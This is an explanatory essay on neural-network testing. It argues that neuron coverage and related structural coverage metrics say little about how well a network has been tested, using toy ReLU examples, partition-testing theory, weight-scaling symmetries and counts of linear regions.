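# Why structural coverage breaks down for distributed representations in neural networks

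## What do code coverage and neuron coverage measure?

Structural coverage is the share of a system's internal parts that a set of tests has exercised. Programmers have measured it since the 1960s by counting the statements or branches of a program that ran at least once during testing, and standards for safety-critical software often require a minimum. In 2017 researchers applied the idea to neural networks, whose behavior depends mainly on numbers set by training rather than on rules written by a programmer. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons, or small arithmetic units, that the tests have exercised. It is easy to compute and has several variants.

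A high neuron coverage score is hard to interpret because a network often represents one fact about its input as a pattern across many neurons, and the same neurons are also part of the patterns for other facts. Researchers call this a distributed representation. It makes it hard to conclude that tests have exercised everything the network does just because they activated every neuron.

### Statements, branches and paths

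Take a six-line program that works out the price of a ticket:

```
price = 10
if child:
    price = price - 6
if weekend:
    price = price - 5
print(price)
```

A branch is one of the routes a program can take at a decision such as an if-statement. This program makes two decisions, child or adult and weekend or weekday, so it has four branches. Statement coverage is the share of statements that at least one test runs, and branch coverage is the share of branches that at least one test takes. A single test with a child at the weekend runs all six lines, so statement coverage is 100%, but it takes only two of the four branches. Two different tests, a child on a weekday and an adult at the weekend, together take all four branches and run every line.

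A path is a complete sequence of branches in one run. This program has four paths, one for each combination of age and day, and the pair of tests follows two of them, so path coverage is 50%. In those two tests, the program prints prices of 4 and 5, which look reasonable. The pair misses the bug that charges a child minus 1 at the weekend, even though it has full branch coverage and the single test that would have caught the bug does not. Each further if-statement in a row can double the number of paths, so testers mostly settle for branch coverage.

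Coverage is still useful because a line that never ran was never tested. In aviation, testers write tests from the requirements, then measure coverage to find code that those tests did not reach. Such code may point to a missing test or to a function that nobody asked for. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu et al., 2018) cites a European space standard that requires 100% statement coverage for software at two critical levels. Running a line is weaker evidence that it was tested fairly, as the ticket example shows. It is still some evidence, because a programmer wrote the line to do a particular job and it has now done that job at least once.

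### Neurons and activations

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. The most popular activation function is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero:

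ReLU(u) = max(0, u)

Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are close to the desired ones on a large set of examples.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, work through a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its first hidden layer, taken alone, makes a convenient three-neuron network. All the biases are zero:

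- neuron 1 = ReLU(4x₁ + x₂)
- neuron 2 = ReLU(−2x₂)
- neuron 3 = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂)

For the input (0.1, 0.5), the weighted sums are 0.9, −1 and 0.4, so the activations are 0.9, 0 and 0.4. For the input (0, −1), the sums are −1, 2 and −1, so only neuron 2 has a positive activation.

### Neuron coverage

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced neuron coverage along with a tool that searches for inputs on which similar networks disagree. The tester picks a threshold t. A neuron counts as covered if its activation exceeds t on at least one test, and coverage is the number of covered neurons divided by the number of all neurons. With N for the set of neurons, T for the set of tests and out(n, x) for the activation of neuron n on test x:

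NCov(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

(The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all" in place of "for at least one", but the text around it leaves no doubt about the meaning.) For the three neurons above, two tests and two thresholds give:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on test (0.1, 0.5) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | |
| Activation on test (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | |
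| Above t = 0 at least once? | yes | yes | yes | 3/3 = 100% |
| Above t = 0.75 at least once? | yes | yes | no | 2/3 = 67% |

A third test, (0, 1), produces activations of 1, 0 and 1. It raises coverage at the higher threshold to 100% and leaves coverage at the lower one unchanged. No further test can reduce either figure, because a neuron stays covered once it has passed the threshold. Neuron coverage also has a known maximum, 100%. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that any reliable coverage criterion needs both properties, because otherwise testers cannot track their progress or tell when to stop.

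The threshold also strongly affects coverage in real networks. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) ran the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, through LeNet-1, a small image classifier. Coverage was 100% at a threshold of 0, about 31% at 0.5 and about 24% at 0.75. In ResNet20, a larger classifier tested on photographs, coverage stayed at 99% up to a threshold of 0.5 and fell to 14% at 0.75.

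Pei and colleagues got 57.7% for their own LeNet-1 on the same digits, apparently also at a threshold of 0.75. Differences in training or in how each team scaled the activations could account for the gap. When a network's layers have different activation ranges, Pei and colleagues rescale each layer's activations on each input so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A neuron's score then depends on how active the other neurons in its layer are, and at least one neuron in every layer passes any threshold below 1 on every input, unless the whole layer is equally active.

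### Why code coverage was not enough

A network is also ordinary software, so we can measure its code coverage, but the code is mostly a fixed series of multiplications and additions that the computer runs in full for every input. What the network has learned is in its weights. Sun and colleagues write that a network's control flow is not enough to represent the knowledge it gained in training.

Pei and colleagues measured code coverage and neuron coverage on fifteen networks, three for each of five tasks: reading digits, classifying photographs, steering a car, detecting malware in PDF files, and detecting malware in Android apps. They gave each network ten randomly chosen test inputs, and in every case 100% of the lines of Python ran. Neuron coverage for the same inputs, at a threshold of 0.75, ranged from 0.3% for a large photograph classifier to 33.1% for a digit reader. These results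 rule out code coverage as a useful measure of how well a network has been tested, because it reaches its maximum after only ten inputs. Neuron coverage leaves room for improvement and varies from network to network, but a measure can do both without tracking what the network learned.

To argue for neuron coverage, they draw a small network that sorts pictures into cars and faces, with neurons labeled "Nose", "Red" and so on. They suppose that it mistakes a face for a car when "Nose" and "Red" are both highly active. Ordinary test pictures will hardly ever reveal the mistake, because few of them show a red nose, such as a clown's. On this view, low coverage means that such cases go untested. But the example fits the measure rather poorly. The mistake occurs only when two neurons are active together, whereas the formula counts each neuron separately. A picture of a red car and a picture of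 an ordinary face would cover both neurons, so adding the clown would not raise the score.

### Finer counts

Ma and colleagues proposed several refinements in *DeepGauge*. They first run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest activation of every neuron.

- *K-multisection neuron coverage* splits each neuron's recorded range into k equal sections and gives the share of all sections that the tests reach.
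- *Neuron boundary coverage* gives the share of regions outside the recorded ranges, one below and one above for each neuron, that the tests reach.
- *Strong neuron activation coverage* does the same for the upper regions alone.
- *Top-k neuron coverage* is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.

For example, if neuron 1 in the toy network had a recorded range of 0 to 2, four equal sections would each be 0.5 wide. The two tests in the table, with activations of 0.9 and 0, would cover two of the four sections.

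On LeNet-4, another small digit-recognition network, the same 10,000 MNIST images scored 70.4% on k-multisection coverage with 1,000 sections per neuron, 39.7% with 10,000 sections, 62.2% on top-1 coverage and 9.1% on boundary coverage. Saying that a test set "covers 70% of the network" therefore means little without the criterion and its settings. The refinements capture more than a single threshold can. For instance, a test set that drives a neuron only to its highest values no longer counts as complete. But they all still count neurons, or parts of a neuron's range, one at a time.

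### Features and distributed representations

Whether that way of counting makes sense depends on where a network represents its features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this text is in French" or "this picture contains a wheel". The question of where features are represented is about thirty years older than neuron coverage and comes from connectionism, a school of research that models thought with networks of simple units. The classic statement of the question is a chapter in the two volumes by Rumelhart, McClelland and their research group (1986).

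Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) describe two schemes in *Distributed Representations*. In a local representation, each entity has its own unit, which makes the network easy to understand because its structure mirrors the structure of what it knows. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units represents each entity, and each unit helps represent many entities. Each unit then stands for what they call a "microfeature", a small attribute that an item may share with others.

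Hinton and colleagues illustrate the difference between distributed and local representations with a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. If its representations are distributed, learning this changes the strengths of connections from the units in the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern is similar and uses the same units, so the network also becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions. With local representations, only the chimpanzee unit's connections would change, and the gorilla unit would need some extra mechanism to benefit. Sharing units thus helps the network generalize. Hinton and colleagues still expected separate modules for very different kinds of content, such as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module. Later work on superposition extended the idea to networks that represent more features than they have neurons.

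Nobody chooses between the two schemes when a network learns from examples. Smolensky noted two years later, in *Proper treatment of connectionism*, that the examples specify only the inputs and the desired outputs, so the network itself "decides" what the hidden units compute. Unlike a line of code, a hidden neuron has no author who gave it a purpose, so if it has a job of its own, somebody has to discover that by experiment.

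Pei and colleagues assumed, citing earlier research, that each neuron tends to extract a specific feature independently of other neurons. They give this as the intuitive reason why neuron coverage works, though they concede in a footnote to a figure that one cannot always match a neuron to a particular object or property. They also tested LeNet-5, a digit reader with 268 neurons, by comparing 100 pairs of images of the same digit with 100 pairs of images of different digits. An image activated about 84 neurons on average. Two images of the same digit had an average of 74.2 active neurons in common, and two images of different digits had 45.9. From this test and the comparison with code coverage, they concluded that neuron coverage gives a "good estimation" of the number and types of the network's learned rules that an input exercises.

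The experiment shows that different digits activate somewhat different sets of neurons. We would expect the same from distributed representations, in which similar things have similar patterns, so the result cannot decide between the two schemes. If anything, it is striking that images of different digits share more than half of their active neurons. A neuron that is active for both a 4 and an 8 may detect a stroke they share, or it may contribute to two quite different patterns, and the overlap figures do not distinguish these cases.

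The inference at issue is that tests which activate every neuron have exercised the network's behaviors. A behavior here is what the network outputs over some class of inputs, as a tester or user would describe it, such as "steers left when the road bends left in poor light". The inference takes two steps. The first goes from an active neuron to a tested feature, which requires each neuron to represent its own feature. The second goes from features tested one at a time to behaviors that may depend on several features at once. The example of the child's weekend ticket shows that this kind of step can fail even in six lines of ordinary code. Whether test sets with higher coverage find more faults is a separate, empirical question.

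## Why is a neuron not a branch?

Branch coverage is informative partly because a branch determines which code runs. In the ticket program, the line that subtracts 6 runs only for children. If the programmer had typed 60 by mistake, adult tickets would still be priced correctly, so only a test with a child could reveal the error. A run also either takes a branch or skips it, so nobody has to choose a threshold for counting it as covered. Finally, the programmer wrote the branch to charge children less, and the tester can check that it does.

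Testers also make the less obvious assumption that inputs taking the same route through a program will succeed or fail together. For example, a tester who tries one child on a weekday and then moves on assumes that any other child on a weekday would have produced the same verdict.

### Same route, same fate

This assumption belongs to the theory of partition testing, in which testers divide a program's possible inputs into classes and try a few inputs from each. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class homogeneous if the program succeeds on all its members or fails on all of them. If every class is homogeneous, one test from each is enough. They trace the idea of homogeneity to Goodenough and Gerhart, who called the property "reliability" in 1975.

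In the ticket program, the four paths define homogeneous classes, meaning that the program is either right for every input in a class or wrong for every input in it. It gets every child at the weekend wrong and everybody else right. Branch classes can mix the two. The class of all children contains weekday visitors, whose price is right, and weekend visitors, whose price is wrong, so two tests could take every branch and miss the bug. Branch classes also overlap, since a child at the weekend belongs to two of them. Hamlet and Taylor point out that two overlapping classes cannot both be homogeneous unless the program is right throughout both or wrong throughout both.

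The value of homogeneous classes is easy to calculate. Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, compared partition testing with random testing. As Chan, Chen and colleagues (1995), in *Practical Considerations In Using Partition Testing*, summarize their result, partition testing is more effective when all classes have the same size and receive the same number of tests. To see why, suppose there are k equally large classes and the program fails on a share θᵢ of the inputs in class i. One random test from each class finds at least one failure with probability

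1 − (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂)…(1 − θₖ)

If the tester instead draws k tests at random from all inputs, the probability is

1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ

where θ is the average of the θᵢ. A product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when the numbers are equal, so the first probability is never lower than the second. For the ticket program with four equally common kinds of visitor, the failure rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1. One test per path is certain to find the bug, while four random tests find it with probability 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 68%. If the same number of failures were spread evenly, a quarter of them in each class, both methods would have a 68% chance. Sorting inputs into classes therefore helps only as far as failures concentrate in some of the classes.

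Hamlet and Taylor doubt that testers can in practice find homogeneous classes, where the inputs either all pass or all fail. They prove that every class is homogeneous if a tester groups inputs by both the output the program gives and the output it should give. But they call this partition "in principle perfect but perfectly useless for testing". A tester who could list the classes would already know where the program is wrong.

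### How well it works for ordinary programs

Real programs often violate the assumption. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) measured how closely coverage tracks the ability of tests to detect errors in five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew random sets from the developers' own tests, 1,000 sets of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on, for a total of 31,000 sets. They also made thousands of mutants, which are copies of a program with one small deliberate error, such as a negated condition. A test set "kills" a mutant if at least one of its tests fails when run on that mutant.

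When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored the size of the test sets, coverage correlated strongly with the share of mutants killed. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orderings agree completely, was between 0.79 and 0.95. But larger test sets tend to cover more code and catch more faults. Among sets of equal size, the correlation was typically low to moderate. For Joda Time, a date library, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero, and for Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter kinds of coverage did no better than statement coverage. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but is a poor target.

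Holmes later co-wrote a paper that criticized this way of controlling for size. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argues that developers do not write tests by drawing a fixed number at random, and that because size and coverage rise together, holding one constant necessarily weakens the other's correlation with fault detection. The researchers instead built test sets by adding a test only if it raised coverage, and compared them with random sets of the same size on 231 real faults. On average, the sets chosen for coverage were more likely to catch the fault. However, when the researchers shrank a fault-detecting set to a smaller one with full coverage, the smaller set often missed the fault. Some of the removed tests had evidently caught faults without adding coverage, which should not happen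 if inputs that run the same code either all reveal a fault or all miss it.

A covered branch is thus modest evidence even in ordinary software, and we should not hold a covered neuron to a higher standard. But a neuron lacks most of what makes a branch informative.

### What happens inside a layer

In a dense layer, each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, and the computer calculates every neuron's output for every input to the network. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that networks have no explicit branches, but defend the analogy by pointing out that a neuron influences later neurons less as its output falls, and not at all when its output is zero.

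This argument is reasonable for ReLU neurons. One could write ReLU as an if-statement that passes on only positive sums. If a neuron is off for every test, no test has exercised its outgoing weights, and an error in them would go unnoticed, much like an error in a line that never ran. But the incoming weights help determine whether the neuron is on, so every input uses them. A neuron that stays off when it should be on can also cause a failure.

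With a positive threshold, the analogy is even weaker. A neuron with an activation of 0.3 counts as inactive at a threshold of 0.5, yet it contributes to the next layer. Its contribution also depends on its outgoing weights. An activation of 0.1 adds 5 to a later neuron's sum if the weight between them is 50, while an activation of 2 adds only 0.02 if the weight is 0.01.

Anyone who adapts a test criterion from programs must handle these graded outputs. For the most critical aircraft software, standards require modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). If a decision depends on several conditions, such as "child and weekend", the tests must show that each condition can affect the outcome independently. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang et al., 2019) adapts this idea to networks by treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons that feed it as its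 conditions. A condition in a program can change only between true and false, but a neuron's output can change in many ways, so the paper defines several criteria. Some count a change when a neuron switches on or off, and others count any change in value that the developer considers significant.

The on/off version can give credit to the wrong neuron, as one of their own examples shows. In their toy network, the three neurons introduced earlier feed a second layer. With a₁, a₂ and a₃ for their activations, the first neuron of that layer computes ReLU(2a₁ − 7a₂ + a₃). Take two test inputs:

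| Input | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Sum in the later neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | −14 |

Between the two inputs, neuron 1 and the later neuron both switch off. Neuron 2 counts as on both times, because Sun and colleagues treat a sum of exactly zero as on, and neuron 3 is off both times. Under the criterion, the pair therefore counts as evidence that neuron 1 independently affects the later neuron. But if neuron 1 had kept its activation of 0.4, the later neuron's sum would have been −13.2 and it would still have switched off. It switched off because neuron 2's activation rose from 0 to 2, a change the criterion misses because it only distinguishes on from off.

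There is also little reason to expect that inputs activating the same neuron will be either all classified correctly or all misclassified. The LeNet-5 digit reader that Pei and colleagues tested reads 98.96% of the test digits correctly, and its average neuron is active for nearly a third of the test digits. Even if every misread digit activated such a neuron, misread digits would make up only about 3% of the digits that activate it. A tester who tries one digit per neuron would therefore nearly always pick one that the network reads correctly.

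Branch classes can be just as mixed. The programmer can divide them further by combinations of branches, down to whole paths, and often has some idea which combinations matter. Dividing neuron classes the same way leads to activation patterns over the whole network, and there may be far too many of these to test.

### Experts that run or stay idle

Some networks do select which parts run. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a common design in large language models, many of the neurons belong to separate blocks called experts. A small network called the router scores the experts for each token (a word or part of a word), and only the highest-scoring experts run, for example two out of eight. The layer then adds up their outputs, usually weighted by the scores.

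This routing is the closest thing in a neural network to a real branch. The computer skips the other six experts, so an error in their weights cannot affect the layer's output for that token. The tester doesn't have to choose a threshold, because the cutoff is part of the computation. It is useful to know if an expert never ran during testing, because then none of its weights have been tested.

Counting experts would still be a very coarse measure. An expert can contain thousands of neurons, and usually all of them are computed whenever the expert runs. Training often includes a penalty for routing tokens unevenly across the experts, so a moderate amount of varied text may be enough to reach every one. As with single neurons, no programmer has specified what an expert is for, so two tokens that go to the same expert may need quite different treatment.

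### Thresholds and the scale of a neuron

Within a dense layer or an expert, the tester still has to choose a threshold for each neuron. Pei and colleagues used three: 0 when they searched for inputs on which networks disagree, 0.25 when they studied how varied those inputs were, and 0.75 when they compared neuron coverage with code coverage. For ReLU neurons, no threshold above 0 has a fixed meaning, because we can rescale an activation without changing what the network does.

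Suppose a neuron has incoming weights w, bias b and activation a = ReLU(w·x + b), and sends its activation to a later neuron through an outgoing weight v. Its contribution there is va. Now choose any number c greater than 0, multiply w and b by c, and divide v by c. Since max(0, cu) = c·max(0, u), the results are:

- new activation = ReLU(c(w·x + b)) = ca
- new contribution = (v/c)(ca) = va

If we multiply a neuron's activation by c and divide each of its outgoing weights by c, the later neurons receive the same values as before, so the network gives the same output on every input. But with c = 2, an activation of 0.3 becomes 0.6 and crosses a threshold of 0.5.

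This symmetry is well known. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) derives it for fully connected ReLU networks, and *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) uses the term "ReLU scale orbit" for the set of weight settings reachable this way. Every hidden neuron has its own c, so for any finite test set and any positive threshold, we can make a neuron count as covered by scaling it up, provided it is on for at least one test, or as uncovered by scaling it down. Two networks that behave identically on every input can therefore have 0% and 100% coverage on the same tests.

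*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that the symmetry fails for sigmoid and tanh, two older activation functions that map their input into a fixed range. Training also does not pick scales at random. For example, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights favors the value of c at which a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are about equally large. This makes the scale more predictable, but an activation of 0.5 still does not correspond to any particular effect on the output.

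A threshold of 0 avoids the problem, since ca is positive exactly when a is positive. But it is also the easiest threshold to pass. Sun and colleagues remark that a few training inputs can be enough to reach 100% neuron coverage.

Another possible remedy is the formula (a − min)/(max − min), with which Pei and colleagues rescale each layer to run from 0 to 1. If we multiply every neuron in the layer by the same c, it cancels out. If we multiply only one neuron, it does not. For the toy network and the input (0.1, 0.5), multiplying neuron 3's incoming weights by c, and dividing its outgoing weights to match, gives:

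| c for neuron 3 | Activations | After scaling within the layer | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0, 0.4 | 1, 0, 0.44 | neuron 1 |
| 2 | 0.9, 0, 0.8 | 1, 0, 0.89 | neurons 1 and 3 |
| 4 | 0.9, 0, 1.6 | 0.56, 0, 1 | neuron 3 |

In the last row, neuron 1 drops below the threshold although its weights are unchanged. Scaling within a layer removes the dependence on a shared scale, but it makes each neuron's score depend on the arbitrary scales of the other neurons in that layer.

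Some of the finer criteria from *DeepGauge* don't depend on a neuron's arbitrary scale. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) notes that k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage all rely on each neuron's range on the training data. If we double a neuron's activations, we double its recorded range too, so a test falls in the same section as before. Top-k coverage still depends on scale, because it ranks the neurons in a layer against one another. In the table above, neuron 1 ranks first until we multiply neuron 3's activations by 4. The arbitrary scale is therefore a serious fault in the original measure, but a tester can correct it by measuring each neuron against its own range.

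### Gated neurons and the sign of an activation

For the neurons in most current language models, even a threshold of 0 is arbitrary. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) examined twelve models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. All twelve use gated neurons. Ten use a type called SwiGLU, and the two Gemma models use a closely related type.

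A SwiGLU neuron has two sets of incoming weights, "gate" and "up" (Gerstner and Schütze call the second set "in"). It computes one weighted sum with each, g and u, and multiplies them after passing g through a smooth variant of ReLU called Swish:

activation = Swish(g) × u, where Swish(g) = g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ)

The neuron then multiplies its output weights by this activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer in turn reads and updates. The activation can be negative because u can be negative, and when it is, the neuron subtracts a multiple of its output weights from the stream.

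If we reverse the sign of every up weight and every output weight, the sum u becomes −u and the activation becomes −Swish(g) × u. The reversed output weights cancel the minus sign, so the neuron adds exactly what it added before. With g = 3 and u = 2, for example, the activation is about 5.7 before the change and −5.7 after it. At a threshold of 0, the neuron counts as covered only before the change, even though the two networks are equivalent.

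Negative activations are common enough for this to matter. Gerstner and Schütze recorded the activations of OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of text for *GLUScope* (2026), a tool for inspecting gated neurons. In one neuron whose output weights correspond to the word "again", 67.7% of activations combined a positive gate sum with a negative up sum, which makes the activation negative. A count with a threshold of 0 treats the neuron as inactive in all these cases. If we reversed the signs of its up and output weights, they would all count as active.

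A tester could solve the sign problem by using the absolute value of the activation, but the scale problem would remain. The activation is proportional to the up weights, so we can multiply them by any positive c and divide the output weights by c without changing the network's output. Setting the threshold to 0 no longer helps either, because a gated neuron, unlike a ReLU neuron, almost never has an activation of exactly zero. Nearly every neuron would count as covered after a single token.

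Some criteria based on recorded ranges again do better. Reversing a neuron's sign reverses its range, so the sections in k-multisection coverage switch order, but the number covered stays the same. Strong activation coverage can change, because it counts only activations above the recorded range, and reversing the sign moves those activations below the range.

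## Does a neural network have a finite set of paths to cover?

A ReLU network has a finite set of activation patterns, which are the nearest thing it has to paths through a program. Each ReLU either passes on its sum or outputs zero, and the activation pattern for an input is the record of which neurons are on and which are off. N neurons with two states each have at most 2ᴺ patterns. That is usually far too many to cover, and even complete coverage would leave many errors undetected.

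### Patterns and regions

When the activation pattern is fixed, each layer only multiplies and adds, so the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region.

Take a layer of three neurons with two inputs, x and y:

- P = ReLU(x)
- Q = ReLU(y)
- R = ReLU(1 − x − y)

Each neuron switches on or off along a straight line: x = 0 for P, y = 0 for Q and x + y = 1 for R. The three lines cut the plane into seven regions:

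| Example input | P | Q | R | P − Q in this region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | on | on | on | x − y |
| (1, 1) | on | on | off | x − y |
| (1, −1) | on | off | on | x |
| (2, −0.5) | on | off | off | x |
| (−1, 1) | off | on | on | −y |
| (−0.5, 2) | off | on | off | −y |
| (−1, −1) | off | off | on | 0 |

The eighth pattern, with all three neurons off, cannot occur. If neither x nor y is positive, 1 − x − y is at least 1, so R is on.

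The input (0.2, 0.2) produces activations of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. This one test gives 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0, but it reaches only one of the seven regions. A stricter tester might also require every neuron to be off at least once, just as branch coverage requires both outcomes of each decision. The inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) meet that requirement but reach only two regions. Similarly, two tests of the ticket program took all four branches but only two of the four paths.

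### How many regions one layer can have

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give the maximum number of regions for a single hidden layer with N neurons and d inputs, based on an older result in geometry:

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d)

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of N. For three neurons and two inputs, the sum is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7.

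We can check this by drawing the lines one at a time. The first line makes two regions, and a second line that crosses it makes four. The third line crosses both earlier lines, and the two crossing points divide it into three pieces. Each piece splits one region in two, bringing the total to seven. With more than two inputs, planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents replace the lines. A layer reaches the maximum if its boundaries are in general position, which for lines means that no two are parallel and no three meet at a point. Randomly chosen weights and biases almost always satisfy this condition.

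For 100 neurons and 10 inputs, the maximum is about 1.9 × 10¹³ regions. At 1,000 tests per second, a tester would need about 600 years to visit each region once, and would also have to know the right answer for each test. The maximum is still a tiny share of the 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, conceivable patterns, because most of them cannot occur with only 10 inputs.

That restriction disappears when there are at least as many inputs as neurons, since the formula then gives 2ᴺ. An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. A layer of 100 neurons that takes all of them as input can therefore produce all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) patterns, although some may require pixel values that no real image contains.

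### What depth adds

Later layers can raise the maximum much further, because they can reuse what earlier layers compute. Take this function of one input, which needs two neurons:

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

As x goes from 0 to 1, t(x) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it has two straight pieces. Feeding the result into a second copy makes the output rise and fall twice, giving four pieces. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces. Ten copies use 20 neurons in ten layers and produce 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1, while a single layer of 20 neurons with one input can produce at most 21.

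Montúfar and colleagues describe this as folding the input space. If we fold a sheet of paper several times and cut it once, the cut appears in every layer of the paper. In the same way, a boundary drawn by a late layer appears in every part of the input space that earlier layers folded together. For L layers with n₁, n₂, …, n_L neurons, each at least as wide as the number of inputs d, they prove that the maximum number of regions is at least

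⌊n₁/d⌋ᵈ × … × ⌊n_{L−1}/d⌋ᵈ × [C(n_L, 0) + … + C(n_L, d)]

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, this is 16² × 16² × 529, or about 35 million. The same 96 neurons in a single layer can make at most 4,657 regions.

### Why trained networks have far fewer

These are maxima over all possible weights, and training does not normally come near them. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, trained networks of this shape, with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, to memorize random labels for points in the plane. The networks started with about 4,600 regions, close to the paper's prediction of 96²/2 = 4,608. The number rose during training, and more so when there was more to memorize, but it never exceeded a small multiple of its starting value. When there were too many points to memorize, training essentially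 failed.

They also trained networks with 96 neurons on MNIST after randomizing some of the labels. Counting all the regions was infeasible with 784 inputs, so they counted those along straight lines through the input space. Throughout training, a line crossed roughly 96 regions, or about one per neuron.

Along such a line, a new region begins whenever a neuron switches on or off, which happens when its sum crosses zero. To create many regions, the sum must cross zero many times, so it must either swing widely or make small swings around zero. Random starting weights rarely produce either, and Hanin and Rolnick argue that gradient-based training has difficulty learning them. Their earlier paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), adds that weights producing close to the maximum number of regions are numerically unstable, because a small random change to them removes most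 of the regions.

Their main theorem covers networks with random weights and biases. If there are at least as many neurons as inputs, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

(T × number of neurons)ᵈ / d!

The constant T depends on how steeply the neurons' sums change and how closely the biases cluster. The formula does not include the number of layers. The theorem would also apply after training if T stayed moderate, but Hanin and Rolnick acknowledge that nothing guarantees this. The evidence for trained networks therefore comes from experiments.

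Later work has mostly supported and refined these findings. *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Goujon, Etemadi and Unser, 2022) extended the analysis to other activation functions made of straight pieces and again found that the average number of regions does not grow exponentially with depth. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner, 2025) proved that the expected number of regions is approximately the number of neurons for very wide random networks with a single input.

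However, a network can be built to have many regions. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (Milkert, Hyde and Laine, 2023) restricts the weights so that a network with d layers starts with exactly 2ᵈ regions and keeps them during training. The method works mainly for simple functions of one input.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, trained small networks on growing sets of randomly labeled points and found that the number of regions fell markedly as the task became harder. This seems to conflict with the slight increase Hanin and Rolnick saw, but the sharpest drops often came with poor decision boundaries, so they may reflect the same failure to learn.

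Covering every region is still impractical in general. A network with two inputs and 4,608 regions is manageable, but the theorem's bound grows so fast with the number of inputs that it hardly limits the number of regions in an image classifier. When a network has fewer neurons than inputs, the bound is 2ᴺ regions per unit of volume, where N is the number of neurons. For 96 neurons, that is about 8 × 10²⁸.

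### The total is hard to compute

A coverage score also needs a total to divide by, and the number of regions is hard to compute. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports exact counts for trained MNIST classifiers with only 22 hidden neurons. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so no algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for all large networks unless a widely believed conjecture is false. With two or more hidden layers, even a rough approximation is intractable under similar assumptions. A tester could still count the patterns the tests produced, but could not calculate what share of the total they make up.

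Researchers do not agree on what to count. If the output of the three-neuron example is P − Q, R has no effect on it, and we could merge neighboring regions that have the same formula, leaving four regions instead of seven. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of a region in common use. One of their examples, a network with six neurons, has 7, 5, 4 or 3 regions depending on the definition.

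### Opposite answers in one region

Suppose a tester could visit every region anyway. Let the three-neuron network output "yes" if P − Q is positive and "no" if it is negative. The inputs (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2) both turn on all three neurons, so they lie in the same region. But P − Q is 0.1 for the first, which gives "yes", and −0.1 for the second, which gives "no". A tester who tries only one of these inputs covers the region without seeing the other output.

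Inputs on the same route may not pass or fail together, even if the tester treats the final comparison as a decision and counts its outcomes. Doing so would split the region along the line x = y, and the network would give the same answer throughout each part. But whether an input passes also depends on the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" only when x is more than twice y. The inputs (0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.15) have the same activation pattern, and the network outputs "yes" for both, which is right for the first and wrong for the second.

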